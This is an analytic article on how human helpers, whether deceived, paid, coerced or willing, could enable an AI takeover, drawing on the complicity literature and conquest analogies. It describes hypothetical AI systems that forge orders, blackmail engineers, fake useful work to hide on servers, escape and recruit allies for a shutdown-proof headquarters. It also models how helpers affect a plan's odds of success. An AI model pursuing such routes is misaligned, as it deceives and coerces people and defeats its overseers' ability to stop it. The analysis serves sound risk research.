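# Human Cooperation and Complicity in AI Takeover Scenarios

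## AI takeover scenarios and the assumptions they make about people

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals people would not endorse make the most important decisions about the future. None has happened, so researchers study scenarios, which are written accounts of how one could come about. People's roles in these scenarios vary widely. In some, an AI overpowers a humanity that resists it. In others, people build the AI, put it in charge of factories and police work, profit from it for years, and gradually lose control without a fight.

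### What counts as a takeover

The definition above follows *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021), which compares seven well-known accounts. It is broad and doesn't require violence, extinction or a single moment at which power changes hands. The philosopher Adam Bales uses a narrower definition in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), which covers only cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. Under his definition, a world so full of AI that people can no longer understand or steer it would count as a separate kind of disempowerment. The broad definition better suits a study of human help because it includes cases where people hand power to an AI that hasn't seized it.

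Neither definition covers a dictator with an obedient AI. Davidson (2025) treats that danger separately in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* and thinks it could plausibly be worse than an AI takeover. The two differ in whose goals direct the big decisions afterwards, which can be hard for the people involved to tell at the time. A general who believes he is using an AI to capture a government may be advancing the AI's plan instead of his own.

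A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen in two ways. In outer misalignment, the developers train the system toward the wrong target. For example, they might reward it for reducing reported crime when they wanted it to reduce crime itself. In inner misalignment, the target may be right, but the system comes out of training with a different goal, such as avoiding shutdown. Clarke and Martin credit the researcher Richard Ngo with the point that a very capable misaligned system would probably understand what people want but have a different goal.

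The last basic term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead large enough that no opponent or coalition could stop whoever holds it. The turning point in many takeover stories is when an AI acquires such a lead. How large the lead must be depends on who would join a coalition against the AI and who would stay out of it or work for the AI.

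### Why a misaligned AI might seek power, and why it might not

Bales sets out the usual argument. Some AI systems will be goal-driven, meaning that they choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Developers may build them that way on purpose, since a machine that can be given a goal is useful, or the trait may emerge in training. Power, in this literature, means whatever helps with a wide range of goals, such as money, technology, and political influence. A goal-driven system therefore has a reason to acquire power almost regardless of its goal, and since more money usually serves a goal better than less, it may not stop at a modest amount. Such systems could also succeed, because they may come to outnumber people and outperform them in many domains, and may by then be running military and economic systems that people have entrusted to them. Finally, nobody yet knows how to make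 sure an AI's goals include respect for human flourishing.

Bales calls the case far from decisive. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some of the steps in the argument and partly because he expects people to act against the risk. One objection he lists is that a machine without a body or a social life cannot care about anything in the way that having a goal requires. Another is that training might give systems firm limits on the means they will use, as a person may refuse to lie even for a good end. Prominent scientists also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on neural networks, take it seriously.

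*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* raises a more limited doubt that matters more for the question of human help. The classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI risks little by trying. A weaker AI faces a much more complicated choice because its attempt might fail, so it has to weigh what it could gain against what it could lose.

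### Seven scenarios and the variables that separate them

A scenario variable is a feature that differs between scenarios and whose value changes how events unfold. Planners use such variables because they cannot know which future they will get. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* explains that scenario planning tests a strategy against several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Its key analytical tool, the "strategic parameter", serves much the same purpose as a scenario variable. Ideally a strategy would work in every scenario, but more often it works only in some, and planners then have to judge which scenarios are likelier. A variable is worth including if changing it changes which precautions would have helped.

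There is more than one sensible way to sort the material. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort by how intelligent the AI is, and find that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level. Clarke and Martin need three variables to tell their seven scenarios apart:

- **Speed:** whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest, or grow step by step.
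- **One AI or many:** whether a single system takes over or a population of them does.
- **Alignment:** which unintended goals the systems pursue, and whether the failure is outer or inner.

The "brain in a box" scenario is the classic story that most readers remember from Bostrom's book. Paul Christiano wrote both parts of "What failure looks like" and "Another (outer) alignment failure story", and Andrew Critch wrote "Production Web" and "Flash economy". Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the story in which AI capability rises gradually (a "soft takeoff") but one system still ends up far ahead. The last column of the table below lists the human decisions that each story depends on, according to a follow-up post to the comparison.

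| Scenario | Speed | One AI or many | Alignment failure | Human decisions the story needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner | Develop the AI; release it, unless it escapes |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer | Develop the AI; publish or share the breakthrough |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer | Automate on a large scale; respond too weakly to warning signs |
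| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer | Automate on a large scale; patch small disasters and carry on |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer | Automate on a large scale; respond too weakly to warning signs and small disasters |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner | Automate on a large scale; carry on through worsening disasters |
| Soft takeoff to a decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner | Concentrate research in one group, which gains a strong lead |

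Two of these show how widely the scenarios vary. In the "brain in a box" scenario, a single system becomes superintelligent very quickly, in a world much like the present one, and from then on nothing people do makes a difference. In the first part of "What failure looks like", companies and governments give AI systems more and more of the work of running society, with targets such as reported crime or wealth on paper, and the measured results look good. There is no uprising and no clear point of no return. The AI systems need effectively no ability to overpower anyone, because they never have to do it.

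AI safety and governance researchers have rated a gradual handover about as likely as an overwhelming attack. Clarke and Martin cite a survey in which these researchers estimated how likely different scenarios were, supposing AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, they gave 16 percent to a superintelligence scenario of the brain-in-a-box type, 18 percent to the first part of "What failure looks like" and 16 percent to the second. The figures date from 2021 or earlier and come from a small community, so they are weak evidence about what would actually happen.

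Clarke and Martin's three main variables do not include whether people cooperate with the AI. Neither do the six others they name as useful in general: how far the systems act as agents with plans of their own, how general their abilities are, how strong competitive pressures are, what makes the takeover irreversible, how similar the AI systems are to one another, and whether those systems cooperate or fight among themselves. The closest is competitive pressure, which can explain why a firm helps an AI system by deploying it despite having reason to fear it, but not why a technician takes a bribe.

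The follow-up post addresses assumptions about people more directly. It starts by observing that a slow scenario has to explain why so many people keep deploying a dangerous technology for years. A fast scenario doesn't need this explanation because nobody has time to react. A slow one relies instead on an assumption about society, and its AI systems at first receive power rather than seize it. The post then compares the seven stories by four characteristics: the crucial decisions people make, the competitive pressures on them, the capabilities the AI uses to take over, and how well short-term fixes correct misbehavior.

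Human help appears under the first three of these. Under crucial decisions, the post includes the deliberate release of a dangerous system for terrorism, criminal profit or ideology. Under competitive pressures, it mentions people who profit from a misaligned system and so have both the money and the motive to weaken regulation. Under takeover capabilities, it lists persuasion alongside nanotechnology, drones, biotechnology and hacking. Listing persuasion only as a capability overlooks that its success depends on the person being persuaded as well as on the AI's skill. Two technicians can receive the same message and do opposite things.

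Suppose a plan requires a laboratory. The AI can build its own or accept one as a gift from its owner. It can also trick, pay or threaten a technician, or find one who sympathizes. Speed, the number of AIs and the type of misalignment could be the same in all six cases, but the AI would need different abilities, and different people would be in a position to stop it.

### Humanity as a single player

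Writers often leave this choice unstated partly because they treat "humanity" as a single party. In the clearest example, a law-review article on the legal rights of AI systems, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that under present law humans and AIs will likely face each other in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The conclusion follows when there are two players, but the game treats humans as one player with a single strategy, so it cannot represent some humans fighting the AIs while others work for them.

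A two-player game is a reasonable simplification for asking whether conflict is advantageous. The remedy Salib and Goldstein propose reintroduces many separate human actors. They would let AIs hold property and make contracts, as corporations do, and each contract would be with a particular person or firm.

The same habit appears in estimates of how strong an AI would have to be. Clarke and Martin's follow-up post compares two intuitions. The economic intuition is that a would-be conqueror needs a substantial share of the world's capability, because it "will face opposition from everyone else". The historical intuition is that a small initial advantage can be enough. The post supports this with people who began with almost nothing. Hitler commanded a microscopic fraction of the world's resources in 1920 and a significant part of them twenty years later, and Cyrus the Great at one point ruled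 a little under half of humanity. These cases are at least as much evidence about followers, since neither man faced opposition from everyone or conquered anything alone. It is uncertain how well the comparison applies to an AI, because people may not follow an AI for the reasons they followed these men.

Bales is more careful about when to speak of humanity as a whole. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is the loss of a person's ability to build a decent life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence, as a species, over the shape of civilization. Disenfranchisement happens to the whole species, but it could result from the separate choices of a few thousand people while everyone else objected. Bales touches on this in a note, saying that whether AI systems band together to take power depends partly on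 whether humans have something to offer an AI alliance.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They began with 233 search results from two academic databases, removed duplicates and off-topic papers, and had at least two reviewers read each remaining paper. They found that many of the papers present AI risk as a contest between human and machine, a framing they trace to Alan Turing's imitation game and to matches at chess and Go. The papers treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow, and almost none discussed the social, economic or political conditions under which it might escape control.

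This is only indirect evidence that takeover scenarios treat humanity as a single actor. Bareis and colleagues did not count how many papers do so, and a paper can ignore politics without assuming that everyone is on the same side. Their sample also leaves out books and blog posts, where much of the debate takes place and where Clarke and Martin's own comparison appeared. They are also critics who regard most of these futures as speculative "wishful worries" that should not take priority in policy. Still, people who doubt takeover and people who fear it can both accept the narrower complaint that a scenario about losing control of society should describe that society.

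Writers also have a good reason for not saying which path an AI takes to power or who helps it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* finds that the classic arguments assume an AI strong enough to win by many different paths, and under that assumption a writer doesn't need to give these details. An AI with only a few paths has to weigh each one, and if a path requires a laboratory it cannot build, its chances depend on the people who work there.

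## Kinds of human help and the meaning of complicity

A helper is any person whose acts advance an AI takeover, whatever they know or want. The word covers both a technician who thinks she is testing a vaccine and an engineer who releases an AI because he wants it to rule. The technician would probably stop if she learned the truth, but the engineer already knows it. It is therefore useful to distinguish helpers by what they know and why they help.

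### What helpers know and why they help

The two facts that matter most are that the client is an AI and that the AI is seeking power. Some helpers know neither, some know only that they are dealing with an AI, and some know both. A soldier who joins what he thinks is an ordinary coup belongs in the first column of examples below, because he knows that his leader wants power but not that the leader is an AI. The rows give the main reason for helping, and all the examples are invented.

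| Main reason | Does not know the client is an AI | Knows it is an AI, but not that it seeks power | Knows it is an AI that seeks power |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | An officer obeys a forged order | A technician makes a toxin because an AI assistant calls it a vaccine ingredient | (none) |
| Money | A cloud company rents servers to a front firm | A freelancer runs errands for an AI agent | A guard takes pay to keep the police out of an AI's data center |
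| Fear | An administrator gives a password to an anonymous blackmailer | An engineer deletes a log after an AI threatens to expose his affair, and takes the threat for a malfunction | A mayor keeps the power on for an AI that threatens the city |
| Affection | A man sends access codes to an online girlfriend, not realizing that she is an AI | A user campaigns to keep a favorite model running | A user hides a copy of a model that has told her its plans |
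| Conviction | An activist leaks files to what she takes for a campaign group | A supporter of AI rights lobbies against limits on AI systems | An engineer releases an AI because he thinks it would govern better than people |
| Convenience | A clerk approves a request without checking who sent it | A manager lets an AI run purchasing because it is cheaper | An official sees AI systems taking control and leaves them on because replacing them would be disruptive |

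A deceived helper is someone who helps because of a false belief about who is asking or what the help is for. Someone who knows that an AI is asking for help in gaining power is therefore not a deceived helper, so one cell of the table is empty by definition. They may still be wrong about other things, such as whether the AI will keep its promises.

A hired helper works for payment and may or may not know that the client is an AI. A coerced helper helps because the AI threatens them with harm or exposure. A willing ally knows that an AI is seeking power and chooses to help it. Everyone in the right-hand column is a willing ally except those who act under threat. In willing delegation, people openly transfer decisions or resources to AI, expecting to benefit. The manager who hands over purchasing is a small example.

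The rows overlap. The cloud company is deceived about its customer, but it also rents out the servers for money. Asking what would make a helper stop usually shows which reason is the main one. The company is helping mainly because it was deceived if it would cancel the contract on learning the truth, and mainly for the money if it would keep renting out the servers. Helpers can also move between columns. The freelancer may work out what the AI is planning and then have to choose between quitting, reporting it and carrying on.

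### Traitors and collaborators

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, focuses on human traitors. It disputes the picture of humanity as a mostly united body that would reject a rogue AI, and it distinguishes three situations. In the first, an isolated AI attempts a catastrophe essentially alone, because it judges its own abilities sufficient or fears discovery. In the second, a manipulative AI gets help from people who would oppose its final aim if they knew it. In the third, an AI has enablers, who would keep helping even if they knew its aim.

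The essay divides enablers into "rationalists", who agree with the AI's goals, and "believers", who care about the AI itself. In its example, an AI uses nuclear threats to make the world produce paperclips. A rationalist wants paperclips enough to accept a few million deaths, while a believer prefers staples but fights for the AI anyway. The author thinks believers are the bigger danger because attachment to AI companions could become common and would be hard to detect. But the author also calls the essay half serious and half an April Fools' piece, and held the draft back for two years because it lacked numbers. The distinction is useful, but the published essay still has no numbers and gives no evidence of how many people would fall into each group.

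It also leaves little room for people who know what an AI is doing and help it without sharing its goals or loving it. In German-occupied France, people who helped the occupier in this way were more useful to Germany than its admirers. In 1968 Stanley Hoffmann distinguished two kinds of French collaboration. According to the online history encyclopedia EHNE, "state collaboration" rested on necessity and aimed to maintain public order and economic life, which both occupier and occupied wanted. It could be voluntary or involuntary. "Collaborationism" came from individual conviction or ideological agreement with the Nazis.

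Germany generally preferred to work with the established political, economic and administrative elites. As long as these elites were willing to keep order, Germany had little interest in the extremists, and leading collaborationists such as Marcel Déat and Joseph Darnand entered the French government only in December 1943. An AI in a strong position might likewise get more from officials who want to keep the electricity on than from devoted followers. But France had already lost a war and Germany held much of its territory, so the comparison is more useful for understanding how people might behave after power has shifted to an AI than for understanding who would help it gain power.

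The two kinds were also hard to separate in practice. EHNE calls the boundaries porous and notes that many extreme collaborators thought of themselves as patriots. Digeser (2021), in *Collaboration and Its Political Functions*, points out that France's wartime Vichy government went well beyond responding to German demands. It proposed its own projects, including rounding up foreign Jews, in the hope of a partnership that Hitler never granted. Yet at his trial its leader, Philippe Pétain, claimed to have shielded the French while struggling against the enemy's demands with "a dagger at my throat". Helpers whose side has lost have a strong reason to describe their motives this way, so their later accounts are poor evidence of why they helped.

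### Cooperation and complicity

Cooperation, in the sense that matters for predicting a takeover, means doing something that makes a takeover plan easier, faster or more likely to succeed. An administrator's password gives an AI the same access whether the AI tricked him or bribed him to get it. Complicity means contributing to a wrong in a blameworthy way, and it depends on what the person knew, whether they had a choice and how much they contributed. The distinction matters in practice because the threat of punishment can deter an administrator who is offered a bribe but not one who doesn't know he is doing anything wrong.

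Philosophers disagree about what turns cooperation into complicity. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) is about wrongs that many people commit together and that few of them could have prevented alone. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his central principle, which begins "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate" in their wrong. The principle requires a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in achieving a collective goal. If I buy the wine for a picnic and you buy the cheese, each purchase makes sense only because of the picnic, and each of us can say "we did it". Kutz thinks the same is true of shared wrongs. He therefore rejects the familiar excuses that my act changed nothing and that I had no control over the result.

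Kutz tests his account of complicity on people who say they were only doing their jobs. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. Kutz holds that the engineer is complicit, even though he doubts the company's aims, because he continues to work with it. Miriam, who leans toward pacifism, does Defense Department-funded research in a university laboratory on technology that will probably go into weapons. Kutz argues that her defense, "I only work in the lab", fails because her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

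Pauer-Studer agrees with much of this but thinks the argument relies too heavily on psychology. Kutz says Miriam could not plausibly keep up her story about herself, but some people are good enough at self-deception to keep up almost any story. Pauer-Studer asks instead whether a person's description of their role as harmless is coherent, given their organization's rules and aims. A person can fail this test while sincerely believing they have passed it.

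Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) sets a lower bar. Its main objection to Kutz is that he blurs the difference between participating and contributing. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door has contributed to the troop's project without joining the troop. In the same way, someone who hands Sam a match, knowing that Sam will use it to kill, is complicit without wanting anyone dead. Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions:

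- The contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental.
- The person knows that they are contributing, or is to blame for not knowing.
- The person knows that the other party's act is wrong, or is to blame for not knowing.

Anyone who meets all three has "a case to answer", though they may have a good answer. Lepora and Goodin's short summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), adds that involvement with no causal effect is not complicity. People who commit a wrong jointly are more than complicit, because each is a full principal. Lepora and Goodin call such joint action "cooperating", which is much narrower than the causal sense of cooperation above.

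Above the minimum, complicity is a matter of degree. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book's framework, gives the measure of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how voluntary the act was and on what the person knew. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on factors such as how essential the act was, how close it came to the harm, whether it could be reversed, and whether the person made the plan or only followed it. Shared purpose is how far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows how they interact. If responsibility is zero, so is blame, however large the contribution, as with a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. The first half of the formula can still produce plenty of blame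 when shared purpose is zero, so a hired helper is not excused because he only wanted the money.

The second half does not mention contribution, so read literally it would blame a sympathizer who does nothing. Lepora and Goodin avoid this by requiring a contribution before the question of blame arises. Lepora and Millum (2011), in an earlier paper on doctors and torture called *The Tortured Patient*, accepted that someone may be complicit without contributing. In their example, Victor knowingly joins a neo-Nazi party but does nothing to assist its violence. They think he may still be complicit because his membership signals that he shares the party's goals.

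### Helpers whom an AI could replace

Kutz's account and Lepora and Goodin's differ most over people who are easy to replace. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if only some of the paths to the wrong required it. Suppose an AI needs one corrupt technician and any of a thousand would do. Each of them is then only potentially essential, and a technician who takes the bribe can say that someone else would have taken it. For Lepora and Goodin, this excuse reduces his contribution but doesn't remove it. Under Kutz's principle, the excuse makes no difference, provided that the technician is taking part in the plan rather than just selling the AI something.

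The harder cases involve contributions that are tiny as well as replaceable. Katz, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, objects that Lepora and Goodin's causal condition brings back the problem that one individual's act often has no effect. Katz also doubts that Kutz's approach solves this problem for consumers, because buying something is hard to see as joining a group action.

Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* examines whether individual purchases cause harm. A shop may reorder shirts from a sweatshop only after every hundredth or thousandth sale. Most purchases then change nothing by themselves, but one triggers the whole order. Buyers cannot tell which kind theirs is, so they can know only that it might cause harm. Consumers as a whole do cause the orders, but they have no way of deciding anything together. If one of them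 said "we should stop", Lawford-Smith suggests, another could fairly reply "what 'we'?" People who gradually hand decisions over to AI systems could give the same reply, because each subscription or automated department matters very little and there is no body that could decide for everyone.

In both accounts someone else does the main wrong, but it is disputed whether an AI system can do wrong at all. If it cannot, its takeover is morally more like a flood than a crime, and the people who help it are not accomplices. A person who knowingly helps an AI to power would then be a principal wrongdoer, just as a person who knowingly opens a dam is fully responsible for the flooding. Helpers who knew nothing lack responsibility on either view.

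### Four test cases

An officer who obeys an order forged by an AI can be important to a takeover without being complicit in it. Suppose the order tells him to hand over control of a weapons site. His act may be essential to the plan, close to the harm and impossible to reverse, so by these causal measures he is among the plan's most important helpers. But he intends to take part in the army's work, not the AI's, so he lacks the participatory intention that Kutz requires. He is not complicit by Lepora and Goodin's standard either, as long as the forgery was good and he followed the rules for checking orders, because he neither knows that he is contributing to a takeover nor is to blame for not knowing. If he skipped the checks, his ignorance may be culpable. If the order told him to fire on civilians, he would know that the act was wrong whoever had sent it. He would then be responsible for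 the killings, but still not for a takeover he knew nothing about.

The cloud company has a weaker claim to ignorance, because it deals with its customer for months. It does not want to advance the front firm's real project, so on Kutz's account it is probably not complicit at the start. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the answer depends on what a careful company would have noticed, such as an untraceable owner or payments that do not fit the business. Lepora and Millum say that an arms dealer who supplies terrorists is more complicit the more weapons he sells, and the same reasoning applies to a company that ignores warning signs while renting out more and more computing power. The company can also reverse part of its contribution by switching the servers off. Once it learns who the customer is, each further day of service adds a knowing contribution.

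Kutz's land-mine example seems close to the case of an engineer who deploys a system despite doubts, except that the company in his example means to sell parts for mines, whereas an AI developer does not mean to lose control of its system. The engineer joins at most a reckless release. If the release was reckless, Kutz's principle makes her accountable for it together with her colleagues, whatever her private reservations. Lepora and Goodin would ask what her doubts amounted to. A vague unease is not knowledge, but failing to follow up a specific test result may be culpable ignorance. Lawford-Smith notes that it is not obviously wrong to accept a small risk of causing an injustice, especially a minor one. A takeover is not minor, so the engineer would have to justify accepting even a low probability of one.

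Pressure from an engineer's employer would reduce her blame but not necessarily remove it. Lepora and Millum think that credible threats to a doctor's life can excuse complicity in torture, but that the prospect of profit or promotion cannot justify it, and they expect doctors to take moderate risks to act rightly. By that standard, the threat of dismissal and the fear that a competitor will deploy first are at best partial excuses. Staying can still be the right choice. Oskar Schindler's factories supplied the German war effort, but his position allowed him to save more than 1,200 Jewish workers, and Lepora and Millum conclude that he was right to remain complicit. An engineer might likewise stay to fix the system, although one who only wanted to keep her job would give the same reason.

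A user who campaigns to keep a model running, as users of OpenAI's GPT-4o did in the #keep4o campaign, has the weakest link to any takeover. If the model is harmless, there is no wrong for her to be complicit in. If it secretly seeks power and the campaign keeps it online, she has cooperated with its plan, though her one signature probably changed nothing. Under Kutz's principle, she is jointly accountable for what the campaigners meant to achieve, which was to keep a product available. Without reason to suspect the model, she doesn't meet Lepora and Goodin's conditions either. That would change if she learned of its plans and kept campaigning, which would make her a willing ally. If she also wanted the plans to succeed, Lepora and Millum's treatment of Victor suggests she would be complicit even if the campaign achieved nothing.

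Blaming such people too readily is a real danger. Digeser reports that after the Second World War, people in several European countries shaved the heads of tens of thousands of women as punishment for collaboration. In France, at least half of these cases were based on a relationship with a German, and some of the women had only met Germans socially or through work. Most had done little to help Germany hold the country or fight the war. Digeser argues that the accusation spread easily because it had no clear threshold, so people could treat anything that seemed to harm the community as help for the enemy.

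## How human help can make up for limits in AI capability

An AI that cannot do something itself may be able to get a person to do it. Human help could therefore lower a plan's capability threshold, which is the level of ability an AI needs before that plan could succeed. The reasoning is:

- A takeover plan requires certain abilities, such as signing a lease, entering a building or handling chemicals.
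- People have the abilities that the AI lacks.
- The AI can get some of those people to help.
- The plan can therefore succeed with a less capable AI than it would otherwise need.

Software on a server has no hands, legal identity or door pass, and many people have all three. Those premises are hard to dispute, but it is much less certain that the AI could get those people's help. The conclusion also depends on an assumption that the argument does not list, which is that helpers do the plan more good than harm. They may do the work badly, steal the money or talk to the police.

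An AI that recruits a technician to do physical work needs less skill at robotics but more skill at persuasion, and it has to check the technician's work from a distance. This trade-off suits an AI that is better at language than at physical tasks. Human help matters less for purely digital work. For instance, the AI agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did the hacking themselves.

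Even in some stories about a vastly superhuman AI, the AI relies on a human for physical work. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a 2014 appeal for ideas on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeats a well-known story by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, an AI learns to design proteins that do whatever it wants and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. It then pays, blackmails or fools at least one person into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones.

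### Karnofsky's human-level AI

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) gives the fullest argument that AI much less capable than a superintelligence could win. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers only whether AI systems could defeat the whole world, not why they might attack. He contrasts his argument with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he summarizes as imagining an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that improves itself, hacks software across the world, manipulates human psychology and invents cheap weapons that could overpower any army. Karnofsky instead assumes AIs that can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and argues that they could win because there would be so many of them.

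The numbers come from researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the computing power such an AI would require. Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. A developer could therefore use the computing power that trained the system to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years) or several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, which might raise their number into the billions. These figures are assumptions about an AI arriving around 2036, and Karnofsky presents them as a simplified example.

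A huge population of AIs would still be vulnerable because its servers are in buildings where people can switch them off. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. To get it, they could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment after the takeover. The AIs would give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and acquire property. Because the headquarters would officially belong to people, the authorities would find it hard to recognize the danger. Threats against a political leader or the head of an AI company could give the AIs further options.

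Once the headquarters was safe from shutdown, the AIs there could make money, recruit more allies, research weapons and build robots. They might become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries. When the AIs at the headquarters were strong enough, AIs elsewhere would join them.

Karnofsky also considers a world that limits human-level AI to a tiny share of its computers. He thinks a single escaped AI could then hack into enough servers to copy itself and recruit a few human allies, who would eventually run a huge number of AIs for it. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

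Karnofsky describes human allies as only one of the routes to a headquarters. The AIs might instead hide on a company's own servers behind faked evidence of useful work, defend territory with military drones that people had already given them to operate, or rent servers without an accomplice by posing as an ordinary customer. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on recruitment, though human allies would make a headquarters much easier to get for AIs that control no drones and have found no way to hide.

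He assumes that the AIs coordinate. A commenter on the essay doubts this, because whatever lets AIs trust each other would probably also help the people overseeing them. The commenter asks whether a person could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan if the AIs plotted by email. Recruiting people also risks exposing the plan. Several hundred million copies could approach many potential allies, but anyone who refused could show the message to the police.

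### The conquistadors and their allies

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing in 2020 for the research group AI Impacts, looks for historical precedents in three conquests of the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. Two years later, he made the final assault on its capital, Tenochtitlán, with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of his side. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage, allied with some of the Inca generals and then ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. He also had local allies, and in several battles the enemy had more cannons than he did.

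Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally take over a large region with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training could have conquered Mexico, so he attributes much of the invaders' success to their experience of conquest and skill at diplomacy. He suggests imagining an AI takeover as a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. In this scenario, the side with advisers wins, but by the end the AIs are the real rulers, and the humans who obey them put down rebellions by those who don't. He says he is not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail.

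According to SuperSummary's study guide, the historian Matthew Restall argues that the people of Tlaxcala joined the Spanish because they expected the alliance to bring down the Mexica, the rulers of the Aztec Empire. The *Song of the Aztecs*, a 16th-century work in Nahuatl, likewise presents the war as a local civil war in which the Spanish were one factor among many. Cortés claimed that he had devised the alliance strategy himself, and many scholars believed him.

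If Restall is right, Cortés found an army that already wanted a partner, so he did not have to be persuasive enough to create one. An AI might likewise need less skill at recruitment in a divided society, but allies with their own aims are harder to control, and some city-states that joined Cortés later abandoned him. Those that stayed had their own plans too, but these did not protect them from the Spanish, who later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

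Disease is a more serious problem for the precedent. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* concludes that the epidemic left the Aztecs unable to defend themselves. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* is more moderate and says smallpox was as important to the fall of Tenochtitlán as military resources and strategy. Another Macmillan textbook page, *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, reports that historians emphasize a combination of causes, including the conquerors' boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within the empires.

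When readers raised the role of disease, Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the capital only after Cortés had fought his way out, that it also struck his native allies, and that he still had to defeat a very large army. He added that disease played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, so his conquest, the only one of the three without an epidemic, was also the least ambitious. The three cases are good evidence that local allies can multiply the strength of a small force, but much weaker evidence that a small advantage is usually enough to win.

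They also leave out the difficulty of recruiting in secret, which an AI would have to do while people could still switch it off. Cortés arrived with an army and could recruit in the open.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how secrecy limits the value of help. Suppose a plan has five steps, all of which must succeed. Three are digital, and the AI has a 90 percent chance of success at each. Two are physical, and the AI has a 10 percent chance at each alone or a 70 percent chance with helpers. All these numbers are invented. Alone, the AI succeeds with probability

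0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent.

With helpers who never gave anything away, the figure would be 0.9³ × 0.7², or about 36 percent. Now suppose that each helper has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plan and that a single exposure ends it. With *n* helpers, the chance of success is

0.9³ × 0.7² × 0.95ⁿ.

The table gives the results, along with those for more discreet helpers who each have a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan.

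| Number of helpers | Success if each is 5% likely to expose the plan | Success if each is 1% likely to expose the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI alone) | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 21% | 32% |
| 50 | 2.7% | 22% |
| 75 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 13% |

Ten helpers make the plan about 30 times more likely to succeed, even though there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of them exposes it. With 50 helpers, most of that gain disappears, and beyond about 75, the AI does worse than it would alone. If each helper is only 1 percent likely to expose the plan, that threshold rises to nearly 390 helpers.

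The example also shows that human help lowers the level of capability an AI needs. Even an AI with perfect digital skills would succeed only 1 percent of the time without helpers, because it would usually fail at the physical steps. A weaker AI that completed each digital step only 70 percent of the time would succeed 10 percent of the time with ten helpers.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that they are independent, so that one helper staying silent doesn't change the odds that another will, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. But helpers may share a risk. At the extreme, if one police operation would catch either all of them or none, the chance of exposure would stay at 5 percent for any number of helpers, and the plan would succeed 34 percent of the time. The steps may also be linked, since an AI that manages its helpers badly once will probably do so again. The example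 also assumes that ten helpers can do the work as well as fifty, but some plans need a large workforce.

### How quickly secrets leak

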